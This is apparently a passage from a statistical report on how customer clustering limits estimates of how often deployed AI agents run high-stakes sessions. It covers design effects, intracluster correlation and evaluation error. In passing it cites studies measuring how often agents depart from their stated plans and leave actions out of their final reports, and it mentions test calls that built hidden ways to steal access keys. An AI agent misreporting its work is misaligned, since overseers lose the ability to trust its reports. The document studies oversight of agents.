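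Revenue measures use even less directly than tokens do, because prices differ between models. In September 2026, the most advanced models accounted for 67.7% of the AI spending that Ramp tracks but only about 45% of the tokens. A company that used only those models would therefore have a revenue share about 1.5 times its token share. Flat-rate subscriptions have the opposite effect, since heavy and light users on the same plan pay the same. The concentration in Ramp's figure would disappear when measured by sessions only if the top 1% of businesses paid about 400 times as much per session as the others. Price differences alone can't plausibly explain a gap that large, though very long agent sessions could account for part of it.

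None of these sources counts high-stakes sessions by customer, and those can be more or less concentrated than traffic as a whole. Even a perfect count of all sessions by customer would not show what each customer's agents were permitted to do. In the earlier three-customer example, customer A had 80% of all sessions but 95% of the high-stakes ones, so 1/H was 1.5 for all sessions and 1.1 for high-stakes ones. If A had used its agents only to summarise text, the high-stakes sessions would all have come from the two small customers. Similarly, the largest buyer of tokens may be a company that translates product descriptions, while most high-stakes sessions come from a medium-sized hosting firm that lets agents manage its servers.

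The published figures suggest that some customers are large enough that their habits could dominate an estimate of p. Tokens and money are spread unevenly across customers, so sessions probably are too. How much this affects the estimate will remain unknown until a developer counts sessions by customer, with permission labels.

### Automated pipelines

Pipelines that start agents without a person could produce the most concentrated traffic, since one script can generate any number of sessions, but the data on them is the weakest.

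In its usage report, Anthropic classified 45% of Claude conversations from a November 2025 sample as automated, meaning that the user handed over the task with little further involvement. Automation was more common in business API traffic, where scripts call the model, and even there it was concentrated in a limited set of tasks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. This is some evidence of concentration by task, but it doesn't show whether a few companies account for most of the use, because a common task can come from one company or many.

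Agents use five times as many tokens as humans on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, according to eWeek's *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans*. This figure presumably includes calls an agent makes while a programmer watches it work, so it doesn't measure unattended use.

Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, tested for unattended use by looking at weekends. If agents worked around the clock without people, businesses would use nearly as many tokens on Sundays as on other days. Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

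The data allows more automation than that conclusion suggests. A pipeline that runs evenly all week does one-seventh of its work, or 14.3%, on a Sunday. If all other AI use stopped on Sundays, such pipelines could account for 6.3/14.3 = 44% of tokens, which is the upper limit. If other use had a Sunday share of 4%, they would account for about 22%, and if it matched card transactions, they would account for none. The same upper limit for late 2025 was 69%, so it has fallen since then.

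Many pipelines, though, are busiest on weekdays even if no one reviews their actions, because they start when a programmer submits code or an invoice arrives. If an employee starts 40 agents on a Tuesday morning and then goes to a meeting, the agents' activity also looks like ordinary office work in this data. The weekly pattern is therefore fairly weak evidence about whether anyone is watching.

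Customer-service chatbots may be a newer source of automated traffic. Customer service and support teams accounted for 0.8% of the AI spending that Ramp could classify in June 2026 and 13.3% in October, and Kharazian thinks chatbots may be the reason. Engineering was still far ahead at 72%. If chatbots are behind the increase, Sunday's share of tokens should start to rise again, because customers write in at weekends too. The figures Stevens used end in September, when much of that growth may not yet have happened.

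## Why sessions from one customer resemble each other

Sessions from one customer are usually less varied than everyone else's because someone chooses the agent's permissions, tools, system prompt and approval rules once, and those choices then apply to thousands of sessions. This similarity means that a customer with half of all traffic distorts an estimate of p more than it would if its sessions were as varied as everyone else's.

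### Settings that carry over

Claude Code users can write rules that allow an action, forbid it or make the agent ask first. Teams keep shared rules in a settings file inside the project, and a user's saved approvals go into a separate file, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Saved approvals carry over to later sessions, so the agent doesn't ask the same question again.

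*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes an example of such a file, which lets the agent edit files and run scripts without approval but blocks web access and the folders that hold the user's access keys. Every session in that project starts with the same permissions, and probably none of them is high-stakes. If the file instead gave the agent unrestricted access to a live database, most of the sessions would probably be high-stakes.

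Cloud providers can see part of this resemblance in their own systems. When a model processes a request, the provider can store the intermediate results and reuse them for any later request that begins with the same text. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured this reuse on Alibaba's cloud. With unlimited storage, the provider could have reused 54% of the results for businesses that call models from their own programs. Of that reuse, 97% came from one-off requests rather than continuing conversations, mainly because programs send the same system prompt every time. Reuse between different customers was rare, which suggests that most customers write their own prompts.

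Those data are from December 2024 and February 2025, before most agent use. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) examined newer logs that include coding agents and other tool-using agents. Sessions of the same application still shared system prompts, templates and documents, but in longer sessions more of the reuse came from the session's own history. Two runs by one customer can therefore begin identically and then diverge. The stakes depend more on the beginning, because an agent usually has its permissions before it takes its first action.

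Customers' other habits persist too. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed individual customers on Alibaba's cloud and found the largest were stable in nearly everything except how many requests they sent. One customer sent images of a single size, in similarly structured requests, for 24 hours. These studies don't measure permissions, but a program that sends the same prompt all day probably has the same permissions all day.

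### An unattended pipeline and a person who approves each step

Suppose a hosting company builds a pipeline that starts an agent whenever a server reports a fault. The agent has administrator access, and no one reviews its actions. If 5,000 faults occur in a month, the pipeline runs 5,000 sessions that initially differ only in the text of the fault report. An analyst who finds that one of them is high-stakes can fairly safely assume the rest are too.

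Sessions from a programmer who approves each command resemble each other less. She might have the agent tidy up documentation in the morning and restructure a live customer database in the afternoon. Whether a session is high-stakes depends on the task and on how closely she reads each command, so an analyst can learn little about the afternoon session from the morning one.

Many people approve commands without reading them closely, and someone who approves everything by reflex is not very different from an unattended pipeline. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the resulting code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

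Developers in the survey who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems skipped close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports, but they suggest that some developers habitually produce high-stakes sessions.

### Intracluster correlation

The intracluster correlation ρ measures how alike sessions from the same cluster are. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, defines it as a share of variance:

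ρ = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

Equivalently, ρ is the correlation between two sessions from the same customer. Each session scores 1 if it is high-stakes and 0 if it isn't. Then ρ is 0 if every customer has the same share of high-stakes sessions, and 1 if each customer has either only high-stakes sessions or none.

A simple case shows what determines ρ. Suppose all customers have the same number of sessions. A fraction q of customers have high-stakes sessions at rate r, and the rest have none. We pick a customer at random, then two of its sessions at random.

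1. The chance that the first session is high-stakes is p = qr.
2. The chance that both are is qr², because the customer must belong to the fraction q and each session is then high-stakes with probability r.
3. If the two sessions were unrelated, the chance that both are high-stakes would be only p² = q²r². The difference, qr² − q²r² = qr²(1−q), is the covariance.
4. Dividing the covariance by the variance of a single session, p(1−p) = qr(1−qr), gives the correlation:

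ρ = r(1−q)/(1−qr)

When q is small, both 1−q and 1−qr are close to 1, so ρ is close to r. The number of customers with high-stakes sessions then barely matters, and ρ mostly depends on how consistently those customers have them. In every row of this table, 1% of all sessions are high-stakes:

| Customers with any high-stakes sessions (q) | Their rate (r) | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.49 |
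| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 2% | 0.01 |
| 100% | 1% | 0 |

An estimate of p can't distinguish these rows, however precise it is.

If one session is high-stakes, the chance that another session from the same customer is too equals p + ρ(1−p). In the simple case, this equals r. An analyst can also use this formula to estimate ρ by taking a random set of high-stakes sessions and, for each one, labeling one other session from the same customer. If p is 1% and 30% of those other sessions are also high-stakes, ρ is (0.30 − 0.01)/0.99 = 0.29.

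A pipeline that always runs with full permissions has r = 1. If such pipelines are the only source of high-stakes sessions, ρ is also 1, whatever q is. But suppose 2% of customers run only high-stakes sessions, and 2% of every other customer's sessions are high-stakes. Then p is about 4%, and ρ falls to about 0.5, because about half of the high-stakes sessions come from ordinary customers, who rarely have another.

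ρ also depends on how sessions are grouped, and it can be low when they are grouped by customer but high when they are grouped by script. In the earlier three-customer example, 10% of customer A's sessions were high-stakes, compared with 2% for the other two. Grouped by customer and weighted by traffic, ρ is only about 0.013, even though A accounts for nearly all of the high-stakes sessions. But if A's sessions come from ten scripts, and one script produces all of the high-stakes sessions and no others, ρ among A's sessions is 1 when they are grouped by script.

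### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy is the best public evidence on how approval habits differ between users. It combines individual tool calls from thousands of API customers with whole sessions from Claude Code, a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software.

Claude rated each of the 998,481 sampled API calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy (how independently the agent was acting). Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. The 0.8% that appeared irreversible included sending an email to a customer.

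Sampling by tool call overweights long runs, so it probably overweights skilled users too. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a prompt from someone with expert knowledge of the task led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Calls from the same session also usually share one set of permissions, so a million calls reflect far fewer than a million permission decisions.

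A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If the same customers do both kinds of work, this difference makes their sessions less alike. But Anthropic suspects that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users, in which case part of the gap reflects differences between customers. The developer survey supports this explanation. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in reported autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1%.

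In the Claude Code data, new users use full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. These figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five or more a day, so the experienced users in this comparison are also heavy users, and their habits raise the overall rate above the typical user's.

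The averages don't show how alike one user's sessions are. A rate of 40% could mean that every experienced user automatically approves 40% of their sessions, or that 40% of experienced users always do so and the rest never do. For automatic approval among these users, ρ would be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Differences in experience alone contribute little to ρ. If half of all sessions came from users at 20% and half from users at 40%, the variance between the groups would be 0.1² = 0.01 and the total variance 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which gives a ρ of about 0.05. Any stronger resemblance would have to come from differences between users with the same experience, which the study doesn't report.

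The rise could also reflect individual users changing their habits, or cautious users giving up before they reach 750 sessions. If habits change, a user's sessions from the same week resemble each other more than sessions several months apart do.

### Parallel agents at Cursor

Heavy users also run more agents at once. Hollick reports that over 28 days, 86.6% of Cursor's most engaged users started an agent while at least one other was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the 50th and 90th percentiles. 40.4% of the first group and 3.1% of the second started an agent while at least two others were running.

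Agents that one person runs in parallel often share permissions, and the person can't watch all of them closely. Parallel use therefore plausibly makes sessions more alike and less supervised. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

But the Cursor figures count anyone who did this even once, and heavy users have more chances to. If every new chat had a 1% chance of overlapping with another, a user with 29 chats a month would have a 25% chance of at least one overlap, and a user with 200 chats would have an 87% chance. A sevenfold difference in the number of chats could therefore produce the whole first gap even if users had the same habits. The second gap would require roughly a sixteenfold difference in chats, so habits probably differ somewhat.

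### Interruptions, tests and harmless volume

Users who approve actions automatically may still be watching the agent. Anthropic found that users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while experienced users did so in around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong.

Interruptions are a fairly weak safeguard. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, so if interruptions were independent, at least one would occur in only 19% of new users' sessions and 31% of experienced users' sessions. Users interrupted most often to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interrupting also works only when harm takes time to develop, so it doesn't help once the agent has deleted a database.

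The agent sometimes stops to ask a question, but findings differ on whether it does so more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Among open-source developers, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%.

The suspected tests among the riskiest API actions also affect ρ. They may include a group of calls that built hidden ways to steal access keys, which scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Tests usually come in batches from one customer with identical settings, so an analyst who mistakes them for real work will overestimate p and probably ρ too.

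High-volume use can also be low-stakes. Automated checks that a system was still running scored 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. An agent that runs such a check every minute produces 43,200 sessions in a 30-day month, possibly none of them high-stakes. These sessions resemble each other as closely as the hosting company's do, but they lower p. A large customer's uniform sessions can therefore raise or lower an estimate, and the direction can't be determined from the customer's size alone.

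### Published estimates of ρ

No one appears to have published an estimate of ρ for high-stakes agent sessions grouped by customer, but researchers have estimated it for other features of agent use. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions from 205 repositories in an earlier release of *SWE-chat*. Russo studied 26,694 pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents submitted to 403 repositories.

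| Source | What was measured | Cluster | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Autonomy that developers say they grant | Developer | 0.28 |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | How far the agent departed from its stated plan | Repository | 0.155 |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Share of actions missing from the agent's final report | Repository | 0.08 |
| Russo | Time until someone accepted or closed the pull request | Repository | 0.50 |

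Tang and colleagues report that the probability of a breakdown between developer and agent was 0.519 after a session with a breakdown and 0.336 otherwise. This implies a similar correlation of about 0.18 between breakdowns in neighbouring sessions.

All of these values are well above zero, so treating agent sessions as independent is clearly wrong for at least some purposes. The highest value partly reflects the repositories' own review processes, but Russo still found a higher ρ for agents (0.30) than for people (0.17) in 280 repositories where both had submitted code, after adjusting for differences such as the size of the change. A single source can also affect ρ itself. In Russo's main sample, removing one of the 392 repositories lowered the adjusted ρ from 0.39 to 0.31.

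Agent benchmarks also report intraclass correlations, but these measure something other than the similarity of one customer's sessions. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), for example, clusters an agent's repeated attempts at the same test task, so a high value means that tasks differ in difficulty.

None of the values in the table can replace the missing one, because high-stakes sessions are probably rare, and turning a graded scale into a rare yes-or-no label usually lowers the correlation. For example, if autonomy followed a bell curve with a ρ of 0.28, and only the top 1% of sessions counted as high-stakes, ρ for that label would be about 0.04.

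However, most of the public evidence on sessions leaves out the automated pipelines that would push ρ towards 1. Anthropic's study of expertise excluded runs without an interactive user, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, and Baumann and colleagues filtered out data that seemed to come from bots. For high-stakes sessions, ρ could plausibly be anywhere from a few hundredths to nearly 1. A developer that labels a sample of sessions and knows which customer each one came from could calculate ρ directly.

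## How clustering reduces the information in a sample

A second session from the same customer usually adds less information than a session from a new customer, because the first session partly predicts the second. The design effect measures this loss as the variance of an estimate from clustered data divided by the variance from the same number of independent observations. If the design effect is 4, the standard error is twice what it would be for independent sessions, and the estimate is only as precise as one from a quarter as many independent sessions.

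### Customers of equal size

As before, each session scores 1 if it is high-stakes and 0 if it isn't. The variance of a sum of scores equals the sum of their variances plus the covariances between them. Independent sessions have zero covariance, so the formula p(1−p)/n has no terms for pairs of sessions. Suppose n sessions come from customers with m sessions each, and the intracluster correlation is ρ.

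1. Each score has a variance of p(1−p), so the variances add up to n × p(1−p).
2. Two sessions from the same customer have a covariance of ρ × p(1−p). Two sessions from different customers have none.
3. Every session has m−1 others from the same customer. The variance of a sum counts each pair in both orders, so there are n(m−1) pairs to add.
4. The variance of the sum is therefore n × p(1−p) × [1 + (m−1)ρ].
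5. Dividing the sum by n gives the estimate and divides the variance by n²:

variance of the estimate = p(1−p)/n × [1 + (m−1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, in the form that the survey statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965.

In the earlier example of 20 companies with 500 sessions each, every company's sessions are either all high-stakes or all not, so ρ is 1 and the design effect is 1 + 499 = 500. The simple standard error of 0.4 percentage points grows by a factor of √500 to 8.9 points, which matches the result from counting only the 20 companies. If ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 50.9 and the standard error 2.9 points. Even a ρ of 0.01 would give a design effect of 6, because each session is correlated with the 499 others from its company.

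The derivation assumes that customers are drawn at random from a wider population of possible customers. Each customer has its own underlying share of high-stakes sessions, and these shares vary around p with variance ρ × p(1−p). Two sessions from the same customer have the same underlying share, which produces the covariance in step 2. The result is the error in estimating p for the wider population. An analyst who only wants to describe last month's log may need to calculate a different error.

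### Customers of unequal size

Let customer i have n_i = w_i n of the sampled sessions, where w_i is its traffic share. Its sessions form n_i(n_i−1) pairs. Adding these up over all customers gives n²H − n, or n(nH−1), where H is the sum of the squared traffic shares. The other steps stay the same, so

design effect = 1 + ρ(nH − 1)

nH replaces the m in Kish's formula. If an analyst picks a sampled session at random and counts all the sampled sessions from the same customer, the average count is nH. When every customer has the same number of sampled sessions, nH equals m and the formula is Kish's again. *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) starts from the same covariances and also covers surveys that weight some answers more than others. When all the weights are equal, its average cluster size is nH.

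It is tempting to put the ordinary average customer size into Kish's formula instead. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the design effect to texts written by the same person, describes this as a reasonable approximation. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* recommends it only when sizes vary little, and offers the largest cluster size as a cautious alternative. For concentrated traffic the choice matters a lot. The earlier ten-customer provider had 1,000 sessions and an H of 0.307, which with a ρ of 0.1 gives:

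| Customer size in the formula | Sessions | Design effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 100 | 10.9 |
| nH | 307 | 31.6 |
| Largest customer | 500 | 50.9 |

Using the ordinary average cluster size in the design effect understates the variance by a factor of almost three. An analyst can correct this knowing only the average size and how much sizes vary. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* multiplies the average size in the design effect by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their average. This product equals nH.

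The formula with nH also assumes that a customer's size is unrelated to how it uses agents. If the largest customers are the most likely to run agents unattended, the formula can be wrong in either direction (Noonan 2026, *The Exceedance Design Effect*). The pooled sample may then also represent a different population from the one the analyst intended to study.

Noonan's main result is that, for a yes-or-no label, ρ in the formula should be the correlation of the label itself, which can differ greatly from the correlation of an underlying score. In one test, Noonan grouped 11,873 reading questions by paragraph and scored them with a model. Scores from the same paragraph had almost no correlation (−0.003), but a label marking the top tenth of scores had a correlation of 0.064. So high-stakes sessions may still cluster by customer even if risk scores barely do.

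A sample's effective size also depends on which statistic is being estimated. Noonan drew about 1,000 rows of text as whole documents. They gave as much information as about 217 independent rows for estimating the share of rows below the median score, and about 621 for the share below the 95th percentile. If a developer publishes one effective sample size for all of its usage statistics, that figure will be wrong for most of them.

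### The ceiling on the effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. It equals n divided by the design effect:

effective sample size = n / (1 + ρ(nH − 1))

As n grows, the denominator grows almost in proportion to it. Rewriting the denominator as (1−ρ) + ρnH shows where this leads. Since 1−ρ can't be negative, the denominator is at least ρnH, and the effective sample size can't exceed n/(ρnH), or

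ceiling = 1/(ρH)

The result no longer depends on the number of sessions. If each customer's share of traffic stays the same, an analyst who reads more sessions learns more precisely what these customers do, but nothing about the customers that could have been there instead.

For a single customer, H is 1 and the ceiling on effective size is 1/ρ. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which studies people's ratings of model answers, solves the formula for the number of observations needed to reach a given effective size. With ρ = 0.1, the ceiling is 10, which no number of sessions can reach. Reaching an effective size of 5 takes 9 sessions, reaching 9 takes 81, and reaching 9.9 takes 891.

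For any set of customers, a sample's effective size reaches half of its ceiling at n = (1−ρ)/(ρH) sessions. Analysts can use this number to decide when to stop reading sessions and start looking for more customers.

### A million observations

A developer might have five customers that each account for 5% of traffic, with the other 75% coming from customers so small that their squared shares add up to almost nothing. Then H = 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125. If ρ is 0.1, the ceiling is 1/(0.1 × 0.0125) = 800.

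Suppose the developer finds that 0.8% of its observations are high-stakes. The 95% margin, which is 1.96 standard errors, depends on the number of observations as follows:

| Observations | Effective sample size | Margin if independent | Margin with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 1.75 points | 1.77 points |
| 1,000 | 465 | 0.55 points | 0.81 points |
| 10,000 | 746 | 0.17 points | 0.64 points |
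| 100,000 | 794 | 0.06 points | 0.62 points |
| 1,000,000 | 799 | 0.02 points | 0.62 points |

With a million observations, the margin is about 0.6 percentage points, instead of the 0.02 it would be without clustering. The true frequency could plausibly be half the estimate or nearly twice it, even though the estimate looks precise to two decimal places. Increasing the sample from 10,000 to a million observations reduces the margin by only about 0.02 points. With 100 observations, clustering hardly matters, because few of the sampled sessions come from the same large customer.

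For the same customers, the design effect is 2.2 in the row for 1,000 observations and about 1,250 in the last row. In a chapter of a United Nations handbook on household surveys, Kalton, Brick and Lê warn against automatically adopting one survey's design effect for another. For agent traffic, an analyst would do better to reuse ρ and H and recalculate the design effect for the new sample.

The size of this example and its 0.8% come from Anthropic's sample of API tool calls and the share of them that appeared irreversible. The traffic shares and ρ are assumptions. The five shares of 5% are based on the revenue from Anthropic's five largest customers, and no one has published the matching shares of tool calls. The 0.1 is a guess. Most intracluster correlations in trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational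 Research*, but school classes and hospital wards may be a poor guide to automated pipelines. The result depends heavily on this guess:

| ρ | Ceiling | Margin with a million observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.02 points |
| 0.01 | 8,000 | 0.20 points |
| 0.1 | 800 | 0.62 points |
| 0.5 | 160 | 1.38 points |
| 1 | 80 | 1.95 points |

In the last two rows, the interval around 0.8% would extend below zero, which is impossible for a frequency. Normal intervals, which assume that the estimate follows a bell curve, work poorly at such values. Even with ρ = 0.1, the sample holds only as much information as 800 independent observations, about six of them high-stakes. According to *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, a paper on rare side effects in medicine, approximate intervals are neither appropriate nor accurate when the number of events is this small. The margins in both tables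 are best read as a rough measure of how much information is missing.

### Samples with few or no high-stakes sessions

If a sample contains no high-stakes sessions, the estimated proportion p is zero. The usual variance formula, p(1−p)/n, then also gives zero, which wrongly implies that the estimate has no uncertainty.

If sessions are independent and a share p of them are high-stakes, the chance of finding no high-stakes sessions in a sample of n is (1−p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. When p is small, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this "rule of three" to safety tests of models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

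Clustering makes a sample with no high-stakes sessions more likely, so finding none is weaker evidence that such sessions are rare. If a sample has 10,000 sessions split equally among 20 customers, and no session is high-stakes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the high-stakes share. But if each customer's sessions are either all high-stakes or none, the sample contains only 20 independent observations. Finding no high-stakes customers among 20 gives an upper bound of 14%, more than 400 times as high.

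When ρ is between 0 and 1, a common shortcut is to put the effective sample size into the rule of three. *What does soil-transmitted helminth elimination look like?* used a very similar shortcut in a survey of parasitic worms among Japanese schoolchildren. It calculated the upper bound for a sample with no infections and multiplied it by the design effect, 1.07, to get 0.58%. Almost any method would give a similar answer with a design effect that small.

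Kaur regards the shortcut as a rough heuristic, because the design effect describes a variance and doesn't directly measure the chance of finding no cases. Kaur instead recommends the beta-binomial model, in which customers' shares of high-stakes sessions follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints* gives a variance for a customer's count in this model that contains the same factor, 1 + (m−1)ρ.

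But two models with the same ρ can still give quite different bounds. The alternative here is the simple case from the discussion of ρ, where a few customers have high-stakes sessions at one fixed rate and the rest have none. For 10,000 sessions from 20 equal customers with no cases:

| Assumption | Upper 95% bound on p |
|---|---|
| Independent sessions | 0.03% |
| ρ = 0.1, beta-binomial model | 0.4% |
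| ρ = 0.1, effective sample size in the rule of three | 1.5% |
| ρ = 0.1, a few customers at one fixed rate | 1.6% |
| ρ = 1 | 14% |

The two models with a ρ of 0.1 give upper bounds on p that differ by a factor of four. At the bound, both imply that about 14% of customers would have at least one high-stakes session in 500. In the beta-binomial model, an average of only about 3% of these customers' sessions are high-stakes, compared with 11% in the simpler model, so the same number of missed customers adds less to p. A sample with no high-stakes sessions can't show which model is right or provide an estimate of ρ, so an analyst who reports a bound has to state the assumptions about customers behind it.

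A similar problem arises when all the observed cases come from one source. Suppose 80 of 10,000 sessions are high-stakes. If they come from 80 unrelated customers, the 95% interval runs from about 0.63% to 0.97%. If all 80 come from one customer's pipeline, the analyst has seen only one customer of this kind, and the 80 cases are much closer to one observation than to eighty. A single observed event is compatible with an expected number anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6, so the wider population could have hardly any such pipelines, or enough to push the frequency above 4%.

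Clustering reduces the information in a sample even when a customer's sessions are not copies of one another. By the single-customer formula, 80 sessions with a ρ of 0.5 carry about as much information as two independent sessions, and 80 with a ρ of 0.1 carry about as much as nine.

Published safety results can also leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur discusses a test in which Anthropic gave its older model Claude 2 a set of 328 prompts and sampled five answers to each. Anthropic reported that four prompts had produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 gives a valid interval for the share of such prompts, from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive answers, and readers can't calculate the share of harmful answers among the 1,640 from the published count. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled answers were harmful. Similarly, if an agent developer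 reports the number of customers with high-stakes sessions but not the number of such sessions, readers can't calculate the share of sessions that were high-stakes.

### When one customer stays large

As a sample grows, its average normally gets closer to the true value, and the distribution of the average's error approaches a bell curve, so 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average give a 95% interval. Both results require that no single observation, or in clustered data no single cluster, has much influence on the average.

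Hansen and Lee (2019) show in *Asymptotic Theory for Clustered Samples* that if sessions within a cluster can be alike to any degree, the exact condition for the average to settle on the true value is that the largest cluster's share of the sample shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. They show that this is equivalent to H shrinking towards zero, because H always lies between the square of the largest share and the largest share itself. In the million-observation example, the largest share is 0.05, so H must lie between 0.0025 and 0.05, and it is 0.0125.

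If the condition fails, a single customer can keep the estimate from approaching the true value. Suppose one customer always has 30% of the sessions, and either all or none of them are high-stakes. That customer adds either 30 percentage points or nothing to the estimate, however large the sample is.

The bell curve requires a stronger condition. In Hansen and Lee's basic version, the largest cluster must grow more slowly than √n. For a million sessions, √n is 1,000, and a customer with 5% of them has 50,000. Hansen and Lee also give a looser condition for strongly correlated data, which compares the squared size of the largest cluster with the variance of the whole sum. A sample with a fixed set of large customers fails this condition too. In the example with five large customers, each accounts for a fifth of H however many sessions the analyst reads, and in the ten-customer example the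 largest accounts for 81% of H.

The simple case with one fixed rate shows what replaces the bell curve. With p = 0.8% and ρ = 0.1, about 7.5% of customers have high-stakes sessions, at a rate of 10.7%. The many small customers average out and contribute 0.6 percentage points. Each of the five large customers adds either nothing or 0.54 points. With millions of sessions, the estimate can then take only a few values:

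| Large customers with high-stakes sessions | Probability | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 27% | 1.14% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.67% |
| 3 or more | 0.4% | 2.21% or more |

The standard error of these values is about 0.32 percentage points, the same as the earlier formula gives. But none of them is close to the true 0.8%, and the most likely result is too low. An analyst who found 0.60% could not tell from the data that anything was missing, because no large customer in this sample had any high-stakes sessions.

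Adding customers helps where adding sessions does not, but heavy tails limit how much. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, says the usual methods should work well with, for example, 500 clusters of between 10 and 50 observations each. Agent traffic seems to be far less even. If customer sizes follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent α below 2, the largest customer's squared size remains a substantial part of the sum of squared sizes, however many customers join, and the estimate's distribution never approaches a bell curve. If α is below 1, the largest customer's share of the traffic doesn't shrink either. Counts of Anthropic's large customers by revenue implied α values of 0.77 and 0.90. If sessions follow the same pattern, even the first of Hansen and Lee's conditions could fail among these customers.

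Counting customers instead of sessions doesn't solve the problem when customers differ this much in size. One of Hansen and Lee's examples mixes many clusters of one observation with a few large clusters whose observations are identical. With 10,000 sessions, this could mean 5,000 customers with one session each and 50 customers with 100 each. The sample would have 5,050 customers, but its effective size would be only 198, because nearly all of the variance comes from the 50 large customers.

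### Clustered errors in model evaluation

Most of these methods are decades old, but researchers who test language models took them up only recently. Miller brought clustered standard errors to the field in 2024, for tests in which several questions belong together. The formula estimates the covariances directly from the data:

clustered variance = simple variance + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

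Here s_i and s_j are the scores of two different questions from the same cluster, s̄ is the average score, and Σ sums over all such pairs, counting each pair in both orders. If scores in the same cluster tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the variance grows. The analyst doesn't need separate values for ρ and H.

Miller applied the formula to three tests of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one, a design effect of 9.3. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. On MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. That implies a ρ of about 0.28 and means that the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones.

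Software has since made the calculation easier. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, computes clustered standard errors directly from tables of test results and explicitly offers no new statistical methods.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) later found that the formula is unreliable for small samples. It simulated tests with clustered questions and compared several kinds of interval. Only the intervals from a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size tested.

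Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the design effect on real results. One of the tests was GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants with different details. Qiu always drew 100 problems but varied the number of templates they came from, and counted how often intended 95% intervals contained the true score. One kind of interval treated the problems as independent. The other came from a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole templates from the sample to see how much the result varies:

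| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Success of simple intervals | Success of cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The simple intervals had almost the same width in every row, although the true spread more than tripled. The bootstrap intervals did much better but still missed the true score too often with ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks from 12 code repositories, they contained the true score 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two repositories, and never when all 40 came from one. With only one repository to resample, the bootstrap can't measure differences between repositories. Miller's formula has the same weakness, because the deviations within a single cluster cancel out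 and the estimated error is zero.

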